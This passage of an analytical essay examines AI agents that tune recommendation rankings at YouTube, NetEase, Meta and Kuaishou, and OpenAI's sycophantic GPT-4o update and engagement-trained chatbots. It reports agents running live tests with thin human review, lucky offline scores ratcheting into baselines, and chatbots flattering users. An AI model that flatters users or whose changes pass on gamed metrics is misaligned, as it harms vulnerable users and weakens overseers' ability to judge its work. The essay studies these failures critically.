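*F* depends on whether the user is actively engaging with content on the site. As an invented example, suppose the old formula gives a reward of 10 to a video playing in the background and 8 to one the user watches attentively. If *F* is 0.5 for the first and 1 for the second, the new rewards are 5 and 8, and the model learns to rank the second video higher. Wang and colleagues do not disclose the signals behind the letters. The change raised the YouTube-wide metric by 0.05%.

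To find such signals, the agent queries YouTube's logs. It might find that people watch shared videos for longer. It then compares rewards by checking how well each model's predictions match some desirable behaviour, such as long watches. It can't use prediction error for this, because a model that predicts only clicks has an easier task than one that predicts clicks and satisfaction, and so makes smaller errors even if its reward is worse.

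If the agent screens rewards by how well they predict long watches, it may discard one that would have favoured short, useful videos, and no live test will reveal the loss. YouTube could reintroduce its old preference for watch time this way, although the agent can also use survey responses and measures of whether users return.

Wang and colleagues write that the agent can "redefine the business logic of success". It can change what the ranking model aims for, but people still choose the business metrics that decide whether a change succeeds. If those metrics don't measure something, such as regret, the agent is more likely than an engineer to find a reward that raises them but harms users, because it tries many more rewards.

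In this system, people give the offline agent an initial research idea and review the experiment metrics at the end. The online agent starts and stops live tests itself. The final review suggests that an engineer decides whether to launch, but the paper does not specify who approves the launch or whether anyone reads a new reward before the live test begins.

### AutoLR and the KEEP ratchet

NetEase gives its agents less authority. Its AutoLR system improves two feeds in DASHEN, an app for gaming communities. Several language models with different specialities propose changes and criticise each other's proposals, then ordinary programs run the training and extract the metrics. Engineers choose which candidates enter live tests, and people decide in a launch review whether to release them.

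Over several months, the system completed 1,586 offline evaluations. Zhang and colleagues report nine launch reviews with positive live results. In eight of them, the time people spent on content rose by 1.0% to 1.7%. They do not report how many other candidates failed in live tests, so these results do not give a success rate.

The same paper describes a fault it calls the "KEEP ratchet". When a candidate's offline score beats the current version's by a set margin, and no protected metric falls too far, the system marks the candidate KEEP and adds it to the working code. Later candidates build on that code and have to beat its recorded score. One training run was enough for a KEEP, so a lucky result could become the new baseline.

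The table shows how this could happen with a threshold of 0.0010. The scores are invented, and B and C both build on A.

| Version | Recorded score | True score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting version | 0.7000 | 0.7000 | – |
| Change A | 0.7012 | 0.7000 | Keep |
| Change B | 0.7010 | 0.7010 | Reject |
| Change C | 0.7023 | 0.6998 | Keep |

Change A has no effect but gets a high score by luck. Change B is a real improvement, but the system rejects it because it scores lower than A. Change C makes the ranking slightly worse but scores even higher by luck, so the system accepts it. The recorded score has risen steadily from 0.7000 to 0.7023, while the true score has fallen. Besides the winner's curse, which exaggerates the benefit of a change, the ratchet leaves useless or harmful code in the system and makes real improvements harder to recognise.

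NetEase's records of its past thresholds were incomplete, so Zhang and colleagues used 0.001 as a reference threshold. The middle half of all score changes spanned 0.00126 in one feed and 0.00120 in the other, slightly more than the threshold. In the two feeds, 4.7% and 8.5% of evaluations crossed the threshold, while the system kept 3.8% and 5.0%, or about 70 changes in total. The spread reflects real differences between candidates as well as luck. The researchers cannot tell how much of the recorded progress was real.

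AutoLR could have raised its threshold to allow for variation between repeated runs, but this feature was off. The researchers now recommend a second run under the same conditions before any KEEP decision. If the system has no reliable estimate of this variation, it should set the candidate aside without changing the baseline.

Suppose 5% of useless changes pass one run by luck. Out of 1,000 such changes, about 50 would pass the first run, and rerunning those 50 would leave only two or three. Some real improvements would fail too. A change whose true gain exactly equals the threshold passes one run half the time, but passes both only a quarter of the time. A second run on the same stored data also cannot correct for quirks in that data, which the agents may gradually learn to exploit. NetEase has not tested the remedy. For now, the main harm from the ratchet is probably wasted experiments,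 because people still control live tests and releases.

Meta used a related safeguard for the model that ranks suggested searches. *MLE Agents* (Li, Liang and Raj, 2026) describes a system that trained about seven candidates per round, along with a "variance probe" that measured how much results differ by chance. A candidate had to beat the probe by 0.0005, a threshold the engineers set from the average difference between past probes. If differences between identical runs follow a bell curve, a change with no benefit would still pass about 21% of the time. The system accepted 325 of 1,097 candidates (29.6%), so many of those may have passed by chance. Li and colleagues therefore use acceptance to decide where to search next.

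In a later test on live users, the final model, with all its accumulated changes, raised the number of searches by 0.23%, with a margin of error of 0.15 points. This is much better evidence of progress than the offline record, although it does not show which changes helped. The new model also made the page slower, and the agent's objective did not include page speed.

### Who approves live tests and releases

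Kuaishou, a short-video company, has published two systems that go further than NetEase's. *AgentX* (Lao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week deployment in which agents produced 374 ideas. Of these, 106 passed a review that included people, 100 reached live tests, and 10 qualified for release. An engineer's idea was almost twice as likely to qualify (5.1% against 2.7%), but each agent worker ran about 12 experiments at a time, compared with 1.5 for an engineer. AgentX blocks changes that severely damage a guardrail metric. Changes that cause a moderate loss go to an exception review, which can approve them if the gain is large enough.

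The second system tunes recommendations for Kuaishou's shopping business. Jiang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A/B Agent*, describe how it scores live results:

score = weighted changes in the main metrics − *λ* × weighted falls in the guardrail metrics

If all the weights are 1 and *λ* is 2, a 3% rise in sales with a 1% fall in watch time scores 1, while a 0.5% rise in sales with no loss scores only 0.5. Unlike an ordinary guardrail, this formula lets a large enough gain offset any loss. However, the system does apply guardrails as strict limits when it selects a strategy to test.

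After five rounds of one or two days each, the agent's strategy raised sales by 4.8% (95% confidence interval 2.4% to 7.3%). Human experts raised them by 2.7% in 14 days (−0.2% to 5.6%), so the difference could easily be due to chance. Rounds this short cannot detect the slow effects that Google and Facebook found.

Meta has described two AI agents for ads ranking. *Agentic ML Exploration (A-MLE) for Ads Ranking* (Gao, Sunkara and colleagues, 2026) presents the first, which an engineer can stop or redirect after every stage, from the first ideas to the final proposal. This agent sometimes promoted a candidate after one lucky run, until Meta made it repeat runs whose results varied widely. The second is the Ranking Engineer Agent. According to Meta (2026), it works only on the code for ads ranking models, and engineers approve its plans and computing budget in advance.

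| System | What the agent may change | What judges a change | Who approves live tests | Who approves release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube, Wang and colleagues | Training algorithm, architecture, reward | Offline scores, then main business metrics | The online agent | Engineers review the metrics, but the paper names no approver |
| NetEase, Zhang and colleagues | Designated model code and settings | Offline score based on clicks and watch time | Engineers | People, at launch review |
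| Meta search, Li and colleagues | Model code and settings | Offline prediction error | Engineers | Engineers |
| Meta ads, Gao and colleagues | Model code and settings | Offline prediction metrics | Meta's standard review | Meta's standard review |
| Meta ads, Ranking Engineer Agent | Model code | Model accuracy | People keep "final approvals" | People keep "final approvals" |
| Kuaishou, Lao and colleagues | Ranking strategies, model architecture | Live metrics for each business area | People approve the idea, and the agent runs the test | Launch review |
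| Kuaishou shopping, Jiang and colleagues | Ranking strategies and their parameters | Sales, with penalties for guardrail losses | People can block system-level risks only | Not stated |

None of these companies reports that an agent makes the final decision to release a change, but at YouTube and in Kuaishou's shopping business, people have largely handed control of live tests to agents. Users in a live test receive the change even if it never launches, and each round in the shopping business used 10% of traffic.

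### What a reviewer can still understand

YouTube's engineers run around 100 experiments a week with agents, compared with between one and ten by hand. Reviewing them all at half an hour each would take 50 hours. Nobody needs to do that, because most experiments never come close to a launch, but the number of serious proposals grows too. Meta reports that three engineers now handle proposals for eight ads models, work that used to take two engineers per model, so each engineer covers about five times as many models.

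Reviewers can usually still read a ten-line code change, but it is much harder to work out how it will affect the ranking of millions of videos or why it improved a metric. The agent's written explanation may be plausible but wrong.

In its offline research on model architecture, AgentX requires each proposal to include a prediction of what engineers should see inside the model if the idea works. One proposal added a gate to control how much information passed through part of the model, and the accuracy score rose by 0.0003. But the training logs showed that the gate had stayed almost completely shut, so the gain could not have come from the proposed mechanism, and the system did not record it as a success. A one-line correction opened the gate, and the gain rose to 0.0022. This check gives reviewers something to verify besides the metric, but it tests whether the code works as intended,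 not whether the change is good for users.

Better-written proposals may also be easier to approve. Gao and colleagues found that reviewers accepted the agent's proposals more often than those in the comparison group, and praised their statistics and clear account of failed experiments. The reviewers may have understood the changes better, or the proposals may only have been more persuasive. The reported results are offline, so they don't show whether the accepted changes did better with users.

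At Kuaishou, the review before live tests seems to have judged few ideas on their merits. Of the 268 ideas that AgentX's review rejected, nearly two-thirds conflicted with another experiment that was using the same parameter. Only about three were rejected mainly for being weak or risky. Lao and colleagues counted each idea under one reason and gave conflicts priority, so reviewers may also have had other doubts. Still, 90 of the 100 ideas that went live did not qualify for release, so most of the filtering on merit happened in tests on live users.

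AgentX's code-quality score also loses 18 points out of 100 if a person intervenes. This penalty is a reasonable way to measure how well the automation works, but it would give a team trying to raise the score a reason to intervene less.

Good records can partly compensate for hurried reviews, although a record of who approved a change doesn't show whether that person understood it. Meta's search system stores every accepted change separately, so engineers can rebuild the model step by step and look for the change that slowed the page. *RecSys Factory* (2026) describes another agent platform for recommendation systems, in which approval cards link each operator's decision to its effect on the live product.

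Reviewers can save time by judging many routine changes together, using a holdout group and metrics that the agents did not optimise. As with automatic tuning, reviewers should check changes to the reward or the guardrails individually, before any live test. The delay would do little harm. If a new reward raises a metric by 0.05%, launching it four weeks late loses about 0.004% of the year's total.

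## AI model updates chosen by user feedback

Changing a chatbot's reward changes what it writes to all its users. The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in OpenAI's ChatGPT. OpenAI launched the update in April 2025 because test users liked it, and began to withdraw it three days later because it flattered people.

### How OpenAI makes and checks an update

A language model first learns from a huge body of text, then goes through post-training, which shapes how it answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this process for ChatGPT. The model learns to imitate ideal responses written by people or existing models. In reinforcement learning, it then writes its own responses to prompts, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals measure whether an answer is correct,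 helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave.

In simplified form, the total reward is a weighted sum of these scores, like the score that orders a feed.

Engineers test many small changes to this process separately, then combine them in one model and evaluate it for launch. The table lists the checks OpenAI used in April 2025 and how the GPT-4o update did on them.

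| Check | What it covers | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat quality and personality, on stored test sets | Generally good |
| Expert testing, or "vibe checks" | How the model feels to experienced staff who talk to it | Some testers felt it was slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly misuse by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide | Good enough to proceed |
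| A/B test on a small number of users | Thumbs up and down, side-by-side preferences, usage | Users liked it |

Only the safety evaluations could block a launch outright. OpenAI also tested for problems such as deception, but used those results mainly to track progress.

### Changes that looked good separately

The April update combined several changes meant to improve the model's use of feedback, memory and recent data. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Sycophancy is a model's habit of agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of truth or their interests.

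An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and a flattering one scores 0.5. Two teams each propose a new signal with a weight of 0.4, and both signals score the frank answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9.

| Signals in use | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Main signal only | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Main signal and one new signal | 1.00 | 0.86 |
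| Main signal and both new signals | 1.20 | 1.22 |

Each team would find that its own change leaves the frank answer ahead. The flattering answer wins only when engineers combine the two.

However, OpenAI tested the combined model before launch, so separate testing can't fully explain the problem. The A/B test missed it because flattery improved the test's metrics.

### The launch of HH

The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). The article reports that engineers made many candidate versions and kept a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. A version that staff called HH clearly won the A/B test. According to four employees, users preferred its responses and were more likely to return to it daily.

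Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT at OpenAI, began tracking usage in early 2023, when some researchers there saw no reason to care whether people used their work. By April 2025, the rate at which people came back each day had become an important measure of success at the company.

HH then went to Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. A member of the team told the Times that HH felt off, too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users with over-the-top language. OpenAI launched it anyway, citing positive signals from users who had tried it.

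The rollout started on 24 April and finished on 25 April. Users quickly complained of absurd flattery, and by Sunday, 27 April, OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. That night it changed the system prompt to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about a day.

OpenAI and the Times differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy in HH. Both accounts could be true if the team discussed the problem informally and never recorded it as a test result. The employees' account makes the launch look worse, because reviewers would have overruled a specific diagnosis rather than a vague concern.

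OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, so the reviewers had no measurement to weigh against the A/B test results. The Model Spec already included a rule against flattering users, as Fortune pointed out during the rollback, but nobody at OpenAI was measuring candidate models against it before launch. Google, by contrast, pays raters to apply its written guidelines to search results. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that a competitor, Anthropic, had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

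Test users liked HH, but many other people complained about it. OpenAI's first statement on the failure, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, offers a partial explanation. The company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A user may give a compliment a thumbs-up the first time and find it irritating by the twentieth. The people who complained may also have been unusual, and most users might have gone on liking HH. That would be more worrying, because a larger or longer test of approval would then have favoured HH too.

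### Training on head-to-head choices

The Wall Street Journal reports that OpenAI trained on user feedback before the April update, although OpenAI's statements present the thumbs data as new in that update. *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025) reproduces the Journal report, by Sam Schechner and colleagues, who spoke to people involved in training GPT-4o. These people said the model had performed well with users largely because OpenAI trained it on users' choices between two answers. ChatGPT showed such comparisons millions of times a day. Staff called the method LUPO, for "local user preference optimization".

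A common way to learn from comparisons is to give each answer a score, so that

chance that a user prefers answer A = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

If 55% of users prefer a flattering answer to a frank one, the flattering answer scores 0.2 higher. As far as the other reward signals allow, a model trained to raise this score moves towards the flattering answer for everyone, not only the 55% who prefer it, so a slight majority preference can produce a strong tendency to flatter.

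People who worked on GPT-4o told the Journal that early versions trained heavily on user signals had hardly improved on internal tests of science and reasoning. But those versions did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where people compare two models' answers and vote. GPT-4o also led to an increase in daily users that one person called a "wow" bump. Engineers kept using the signals in later updates, although some staff had warned that relying on them too much could make the model unsafe.

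These sources are anonymous, and OpenAI has not published how much weight it gave such comparisons. But their account helps explain why earlier versions of GPT-4o were also sycophantic, which the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data in one later update cannot explain.

### The version that OpenAI restored

OpenAI replaced HH with GG, a version from late March that it described as having "more balanced responses". But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included GG. OpenAI didn't want to go back further because GG had brought gains in maths, science and coding. A later Journal report, which To Vima republished, also found that the model remained sycophantic after the rollback.

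This is a small case of drift, because GG, the version before HH, had already become more sycophantic. OpenAI could undo one launch in a day, but removing the earlier change would have meant giving up improvements that users wanted.

Most of the most serious allegations do not depend on the three days when HH was in use. Adam Raine, a Californian teenager, began discussing suicide with ChatGPT in March 2025 and died in April. His parents sued OpenAI that August. The Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases cannot show how often ChatGPT caused a crisis, and OpenAI says it is unclear whether these people would have become ill anyway.

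OpenAI could not have checked this from its records in early 2025, because it was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress. When it later analysed a sample, it found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, equivalent to 560,000 people. If an update raised that share to 0.084%, a test would need about 616,000 users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise. Among the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week in April 2025, the same rise would mean 70,000 more people with these possible signs.

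Whether these users return each day could also be a poor guide to their welfare. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, so more use is not a reliable sign that someone is doing well. The study does not show that heavy use harmed them, because lonely or troubled people may use ChatGPT more.

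### What became of the promised reforms

OpenAI promised several reforms after the rollback. The table sets each one beside the most relevant later event.

| Promise in April and May 2025 | What followed | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Test for sycophancy before launch | GPT-5's safety report included a sycophancy test in August 2025 | OpenAI |
| Measure how well models follow the written rules | In October 2025, changes to GPT-5 cut answers that broke the mental health rules by 65% | Low |
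| Let behaviour problems block a launch, even if A/B results are good | In December 2025, executives overruled staff who wanted to delay GPT-5.2 | Low |
| Give more weight to expert testers | OpenAI said it balanced user feedback with expert review | Low |
| Give more weight to long-term satisfaction | In October 2025, OpenAI set a goal of 5% more daily users | Hill and Valentino-DeVries |
| Offer an opt-in "alpha" test for some updates | Neither newspaper mentions one | – |
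| Explain updates, including small ones | OpenAI announced GPT-4o's retirement about two weeks ahead | To Vima |
| Give users more control over personality | Users could choose a tone and adjust warmth | To Vima |

The promise OpenAI most clearly kept was to test for sycophancy. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a sycophancy score of 0.052, down from 0.145 for GPT-4o, where lower is better. In early measurements on live conversations, sycophancy also fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying ones. Outside experts agreed that GPT-5 was safer, including psychiatrists at Stanford University who compared it with GPT-4o. But they found that it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

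It is less clear whether behaviour problems can now stop a launch. The staff who wanted to delay GPT-5.2 asked for time to improve it, and the Journal does not report that they objected to its personality. There is better evidence that someone can delay a model. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors OpenAI's nonprofit, the chair of the board's safety committee testified that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models". The quoted testimony does not include the reasons, so it is unclear whether the committee would act on a warning like the one about HH.

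OpenAI set the October 2025 goal after Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. OpenAI had blamed the April failure on short-term feedback, and the new goal was close to one of the measures on which HH had won. A company-wide goal is not a rule for deciding which updates to launch, and OpenAI can also gain users by making ChatGPT faster or more reliable. Hannah Wong, an OpenAI spokeswoman, said the company pays attention to whether people return because that shows the product is useful, an argument similar to YouTube's earlier defense of watch time.

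In December 2025 Altman declared a "code red" and told staff to concentrate on ChatGPT. His memo sought better speed, reliability and personalisation, according to the Associated Press. The Journal reports that he also called for "better use of user signals" and wanted OpenAI to top LM Arena. He apparently believed that the company had dealt with the worst effects of training on such signals and could now benefit from them. OpenAI said it had adjusted its training so that user feedback would not have too much influence. This may be right, because feedback is useful in moderation and OpenAI now had a test for one of its known side effects. But OpenAI has not disclosed how it limits the signal, so outsiders cannot check its claim.

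OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, sets out a more formal process. A model now needs a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release, so reviewers have several chances to stop it instead of one. But the process mainly covers containing models, monitoring them and preventing misuse. The decision about HH was a choice between versions of a chatbot's personality, and a slightly too flattering update could pass every check designed for more dangerous behaviour.

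### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI tried to retire GPT-4o in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Users protested that the new model was cold, and within days Altman restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. OpenAI finally retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. The company said publicly that it did so because few people still used the model. People briefed on the decision told the Journal that officials had also said in internal meetings that the model's potential for harm was hard to contain.

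OpenAI reported that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts this at about 100,000 people, while the Journal put it at possibly hundreds of thousands. The share understates how many people liked the model, because users had to pay at least $20 a month and select it again for every new chat.

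Some users were deeply attached to GPT-4o. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, credited it with talking him out of a suicide attempt, and more than 20,000 people signed petitions over its retirement. Lawyers for people who had died or become ill said the warm, affirming manner these users valued was dangerous. Altman said that some users loved the model and that it was causing others harm "that they really didn't want". An average preference score cannot settle a conflict like this, because a benefit to one user does not cancel a harm to another.

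### Legal action over ChatGPT's design

By February 2026, a California judge had agreed to consolidate 13 lawsuits over suicides, mental breakdowns and other harm involving ChatGPT users. On 1 June, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. PPC Land reports that the state's complaint quotes OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". Companies may become less willing to explain their failures if their explanations are quoted in lawsuits against them.

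On 12 June New York's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena on behalf of a group of states. *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General* (Goddard, 2026) reports that the subpoena, which the Journal saw, demanded records on "user engagement and retention", "model sycophancy" and other subjects. The investigation could therefore reveal how OpenAI weighs these metrics when it decides on a launch.

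Many reports, including Stan's *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (2026), put the number of attorneys general investigating OpenAI at 42. The news agencies were more cautious. Reuters' *OpenAI under investigation by group of state attorneys general, source says* (Méndez and Seetharaman, 2026) gave no number, and *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm as IPO looms* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, mentioned only "several states". eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* connects the figure with a warning letter sent to AI companies in December 2025, so 42 may be the number of people who signed that letter. OpenAI has publicly responded to the investigation, so its existence is not in doubt, but a subpoena only demands information and does not establish that the company did anything wrong.

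On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia separately sued OpenAI in their own courts. Their central claim, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), is that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable and engaging to win users' trust, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions and giving dangerous advice. Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that the states also accuse OpenAI of misleading people into thinking that it tests ChatGPT adequately. The states want courts to order changes to ChatGPT as well as penalties and damages, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026).

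These are allegations, and some may concern versions of ChatGPT that people can no longer use. The Associated Press notes that all the incidents in the lawsuits may predate the version for teenagers that OpenAI introduced in August 2026. In Levy (2026), *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, OpenAI replied that nearly nine in ten teenage users use ChatGPT for learning, information or productivity, and that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on it. That average could still include a small group of very heavy users, whom the lawsuits mostly concern.

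### Engagement as the goal at Chai and Meta

OpenAI describes sycophancy as an unintended effect of user feedback, but Chai Research, which runs an app of companion chatbots, has deliberately trained for engagement and published the results. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), Irvine, Boubert and colleagues describe training a reward model on signs of interest in past conversations, such as whether the user carried on chatting. The chatbot then wrote several replies to each message, and the reward model picked the one with the highest predicted engagement.

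In A/B tests on groups of 10,000 new users, the method lengthened the average conversation by up to 70% and raised retention, the share of users who came back, by more than 30%. These gains are far larger than those at large platforms, which are usually well under 1%, though a small, early chatbot is easier to improve than a mature product. They also show how much a developer can change people's behaviour by choosing between replies, without retraining the language model.

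Longer conversations may mean only that users find it hard to stop, as in Kleinberg and colleagues' model. Retention is somewhat better evidence of value, but people may return to an AI companion because they are lonely and it has replaced other company. The tests did not measure whether users were better off.

Meta has also worked on bringing people back to its chatbots. Business Insider reported in July 2025 that contractors were helping to train customisable bots to message users first and refer to earlier conversations. The project's guidelines listed user retention as one of its aims. Meta allowed a bot to write only to someone who had sent it at least five messages in the previous two weeks, and required it to stop if the person ignored its first follow-up. These messages resemble notifications, but appear to come from a companion who remembers the user.

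A month later, 44 state attorneys general wrote to twelve companies, including Meta, Chai, OpenAI and Anthropic, about chatbots and children. The Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Demands Companies End Predatory AI Interactions with Kids* (2025) cites internal Meta documents that allowed the company's assistants to "flirt and engage in romantic roleplay with children". Meta said these passages were mistakes and that it had removed them. The documents are evidence that Meta's rules permitted this behavior, but not that Meta adopted the rules because of an engagement test.

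### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Developers can also select models using the votes of people outside their own products. LM Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, turns its visitors' votes into a rating for each model:

chance that model A beats model B = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

On Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two models' answers, a model rated 100 points higher should win about 64% of comparisons. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that the site let some developers test many private versions and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing its Llama 4 models in April 2025.

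This practice produces a winner's curse. If 27 versions were equally good and each rating had a standard error of 8 points, the top-rated one would still score about 16 points above its true rating. That is a modest advantage, equivalent to winning 52% of comparisons instead of 50%. LM Arena disputed the criticism, arguing that any developer could submit versions and some chose to submit more.

Repeated testing has a larger effect when the versions actually differ in how much voters like them. Meta advertised a rating of 1417 for Llama 4 Maverick, which put it second on the leaderboard, but the rating came from an experimental version tuned for conversation. The version Meta released to the public ranked 32nd when LM Arena tested it. LM Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the first model was customised, and changed its own policies. Luck alone could hardly explain a gap that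 wide. Voters liked the tuned version more, but their votes could not show whether it was more accurate or just more charming.

OpenAI had seen the same pattern when early versions of GPT-4o did well on LM Arena but showed little improvement on the company's own tests of reasoning. Altman's aim of topping the site in December 2025 therefore gave staff a reason to pursue user preference, even though OpenAI had good evidence that users could prefer a model that wasn't much more capable.

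### Faults that users noticed first

User feedback can also expose a bad update that a developer's own tests missed. In August 2025 some users complained that Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, was giving worse answers. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traced the complaints to three faults in the systems that run its models. One fault sent some requests to servers with the wrong configuration, and in its worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests to the Claude Sonnet 4 model.

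Anthropic's evaluations had missed the decline users described, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The three faults also produced different symptoms on different machines, so the complaints looked inconsistent. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations, which made the faults harder to reproduce. Anthropic concluded that it had relied too much on noisy evaluations and said it would run more sensitive ones continuously on its live systems.

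These updates differed from OpenAI's because Anthropic had not chosen them to please users, and users disliked the result. Their complaints led engineers to a fault. OpenAI similarly wrote that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret, since a user may give one to a correct answer or a merely flattering one.

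## How far the precedent carries over to AI

The GPT-4o update failed in a way that YouTube's and Facebook's engineers would recognise, because the version that did best in the test had a fault that the test rewarded. One resemblance does not show that AI developers should expect the platforms' other problems or copy their remedies. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. AI developers approve model updates in much the same way as platforms approve ranking changes.
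2. The platforms' failures came from this way of approving changes.
3. The same causes act on AI updates.
4. Remedies that would have helped the platforms would also help AI developers.

The argument is much weaker if any of its premises is false. For example, if the platforms' failures came from advertising and not from their launch process, a chatbot company funded by subscriptions could safely copy that process.

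### Who makes the argument and who rejects it

People compared AI companies with social media well before the GPT-4o update. Schneier on Security's *Let’s Not Make the Same Mistakes with AI* argued in March 2024 that the unregulated growth of social media holds lessons that "apply directly" to AI companies.

Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI for two years, resigned in February 2026, the week the company began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. In her New York Times essay, reprinted by DT Next as *OpenAI is making the mistakes Facebook made. I quit*, she recalled that Facebook once promised users control over their data and a vote on policy changes. Those commitments gradually eroded, she argued, because the advertising model rewarded engagement. She expected OpenAI's first advertisements to follow its published principles, but feared that later ones would not. She did not think advertising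 was wrong in itself, and one of her proposals was a board of independent experts and users' representatives with binding authority over how the company uses conversations for advertising.

Other people expect AI to do better than social media, by elevating expertise instead of amplifying outrage and moderating people's opinions instead of entrenching them. An opinion piece in the Miami Herald summarises this view and rejects it. It argues that chatbots are a more potent version of the same problem, because they speak in the first person, adapt to each user's reactions and are trusted more than a Facebook feed. In an interview for the Center for Humane Technology, Daniel Barcay also said that chatbots differ from social media, whose companies he described as competing for attention by exploiting people's cravings.

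OpenAI also rejects part of the comparison. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), it tells users its goals "are aligned with yours", because people whom ChatGPT really helps will want to keep subscribing.

Most of this debate is about business incentives. Hitzig's argument does not depend on OpenAI having run A/B tests, and if she is right, a better launch review would leave the main cause in place. The precedent's relevance to launch review therefore depends largely on whether the platforms' failures came from their launch process or from what their owners wanted.

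### Similar tests but fewer launches

OpenAI shares software and staff with the platform industry, as well as methods. In September 2025 it announced that it was buying Statsig, whose A/B testing software it already used. OpenAI's *Vijaye Raji to become CTO of Applications with acquisition of Statsig* (2025) says the software had "played a central role" in how OpenAI ships products. Raji, Statsig's founder, had led consumer engineering at Meta for a decade and would now run product engineering for ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex.

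Meta has gone further and trained chat models for engagement. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes 15 generations of the model behind the AI characters that people can create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. For each generation, trained annotators chose the more engaging reply from each pair, and Meta trained a reward model on their choices. Other models predicted whether a user would give a thumbs-up or carry on chatting within ten minutes, and Meta used these predictions to select training examples. It then ran a seven-day A/B test.

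Seven of the eight models that Meta deployed between July 2024 and April 2025 raised engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. The models also went from following instructions 59.2% of the time to 84.8%, so Meta was improving more than engagement. But Nie and colleagues set out to assess steerability, safety and engagement, none of which shows whether people were better off for talking to the characters.

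Gains from updating an AI model are far larger than those from a typical ranking change, so they are easier to detect. With the earlier figures for daily use, detecting a gain of 0.2% takes about 7 million users in each group, but detecting a gain of 10% takes about 2,800. Side effects are also larger, so a developer that measures the right guardrail has a good chance of seeing a loss that a test of one small ranking change would miss.

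Model updates are also much rarer than changes to search. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, whereas Google changes search thousands of times a year. OpenAI's updates often combined many small adjustments, so the gap in the total number of changes may be smaller than it looks. The first premise therefore holds for consumer chatbots at OpenAI and Meta, except that people there make fewer, larger launch decisions and can spend more time on each.

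### Swapping the metric and the incentives

A thought experiment helps separate the launch process from the owner's motives. Suppose a platform keeps its A/B tests and launch reviews but judges changes by a different metric. Then suppose it keeps its old metric but belongs to a public broadcaster with a fixed budget, which gains nothing when people use the site more.

In 2012, YouTube replaced views with watch time as its metric but went on testing and launching changes as before. Most of the misleading videos began to disappear. A later metric based on viewers' ratings could have counted against videos that people regretted watching. But a new metric can also create a new problem, as Facebook found when its "meaningful social interactions" (MSI) metric rewarded arguments.

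The broadcaster would have had most of the same failures. If it judged launches by views, videos with misleading titles would still do better in its tests, and under MSI, publishers would still reach more people by starting arguments. But it would have had less reason to ignore warnings, because it would have lost no revenue by accepting Zunger's proposal on borderline videos or by removing downstream MSI.

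| Failure | Same process, different metric | Same metric, different incentives |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading videos on YouTube | Mostly prevented by watch time | Not prevented |
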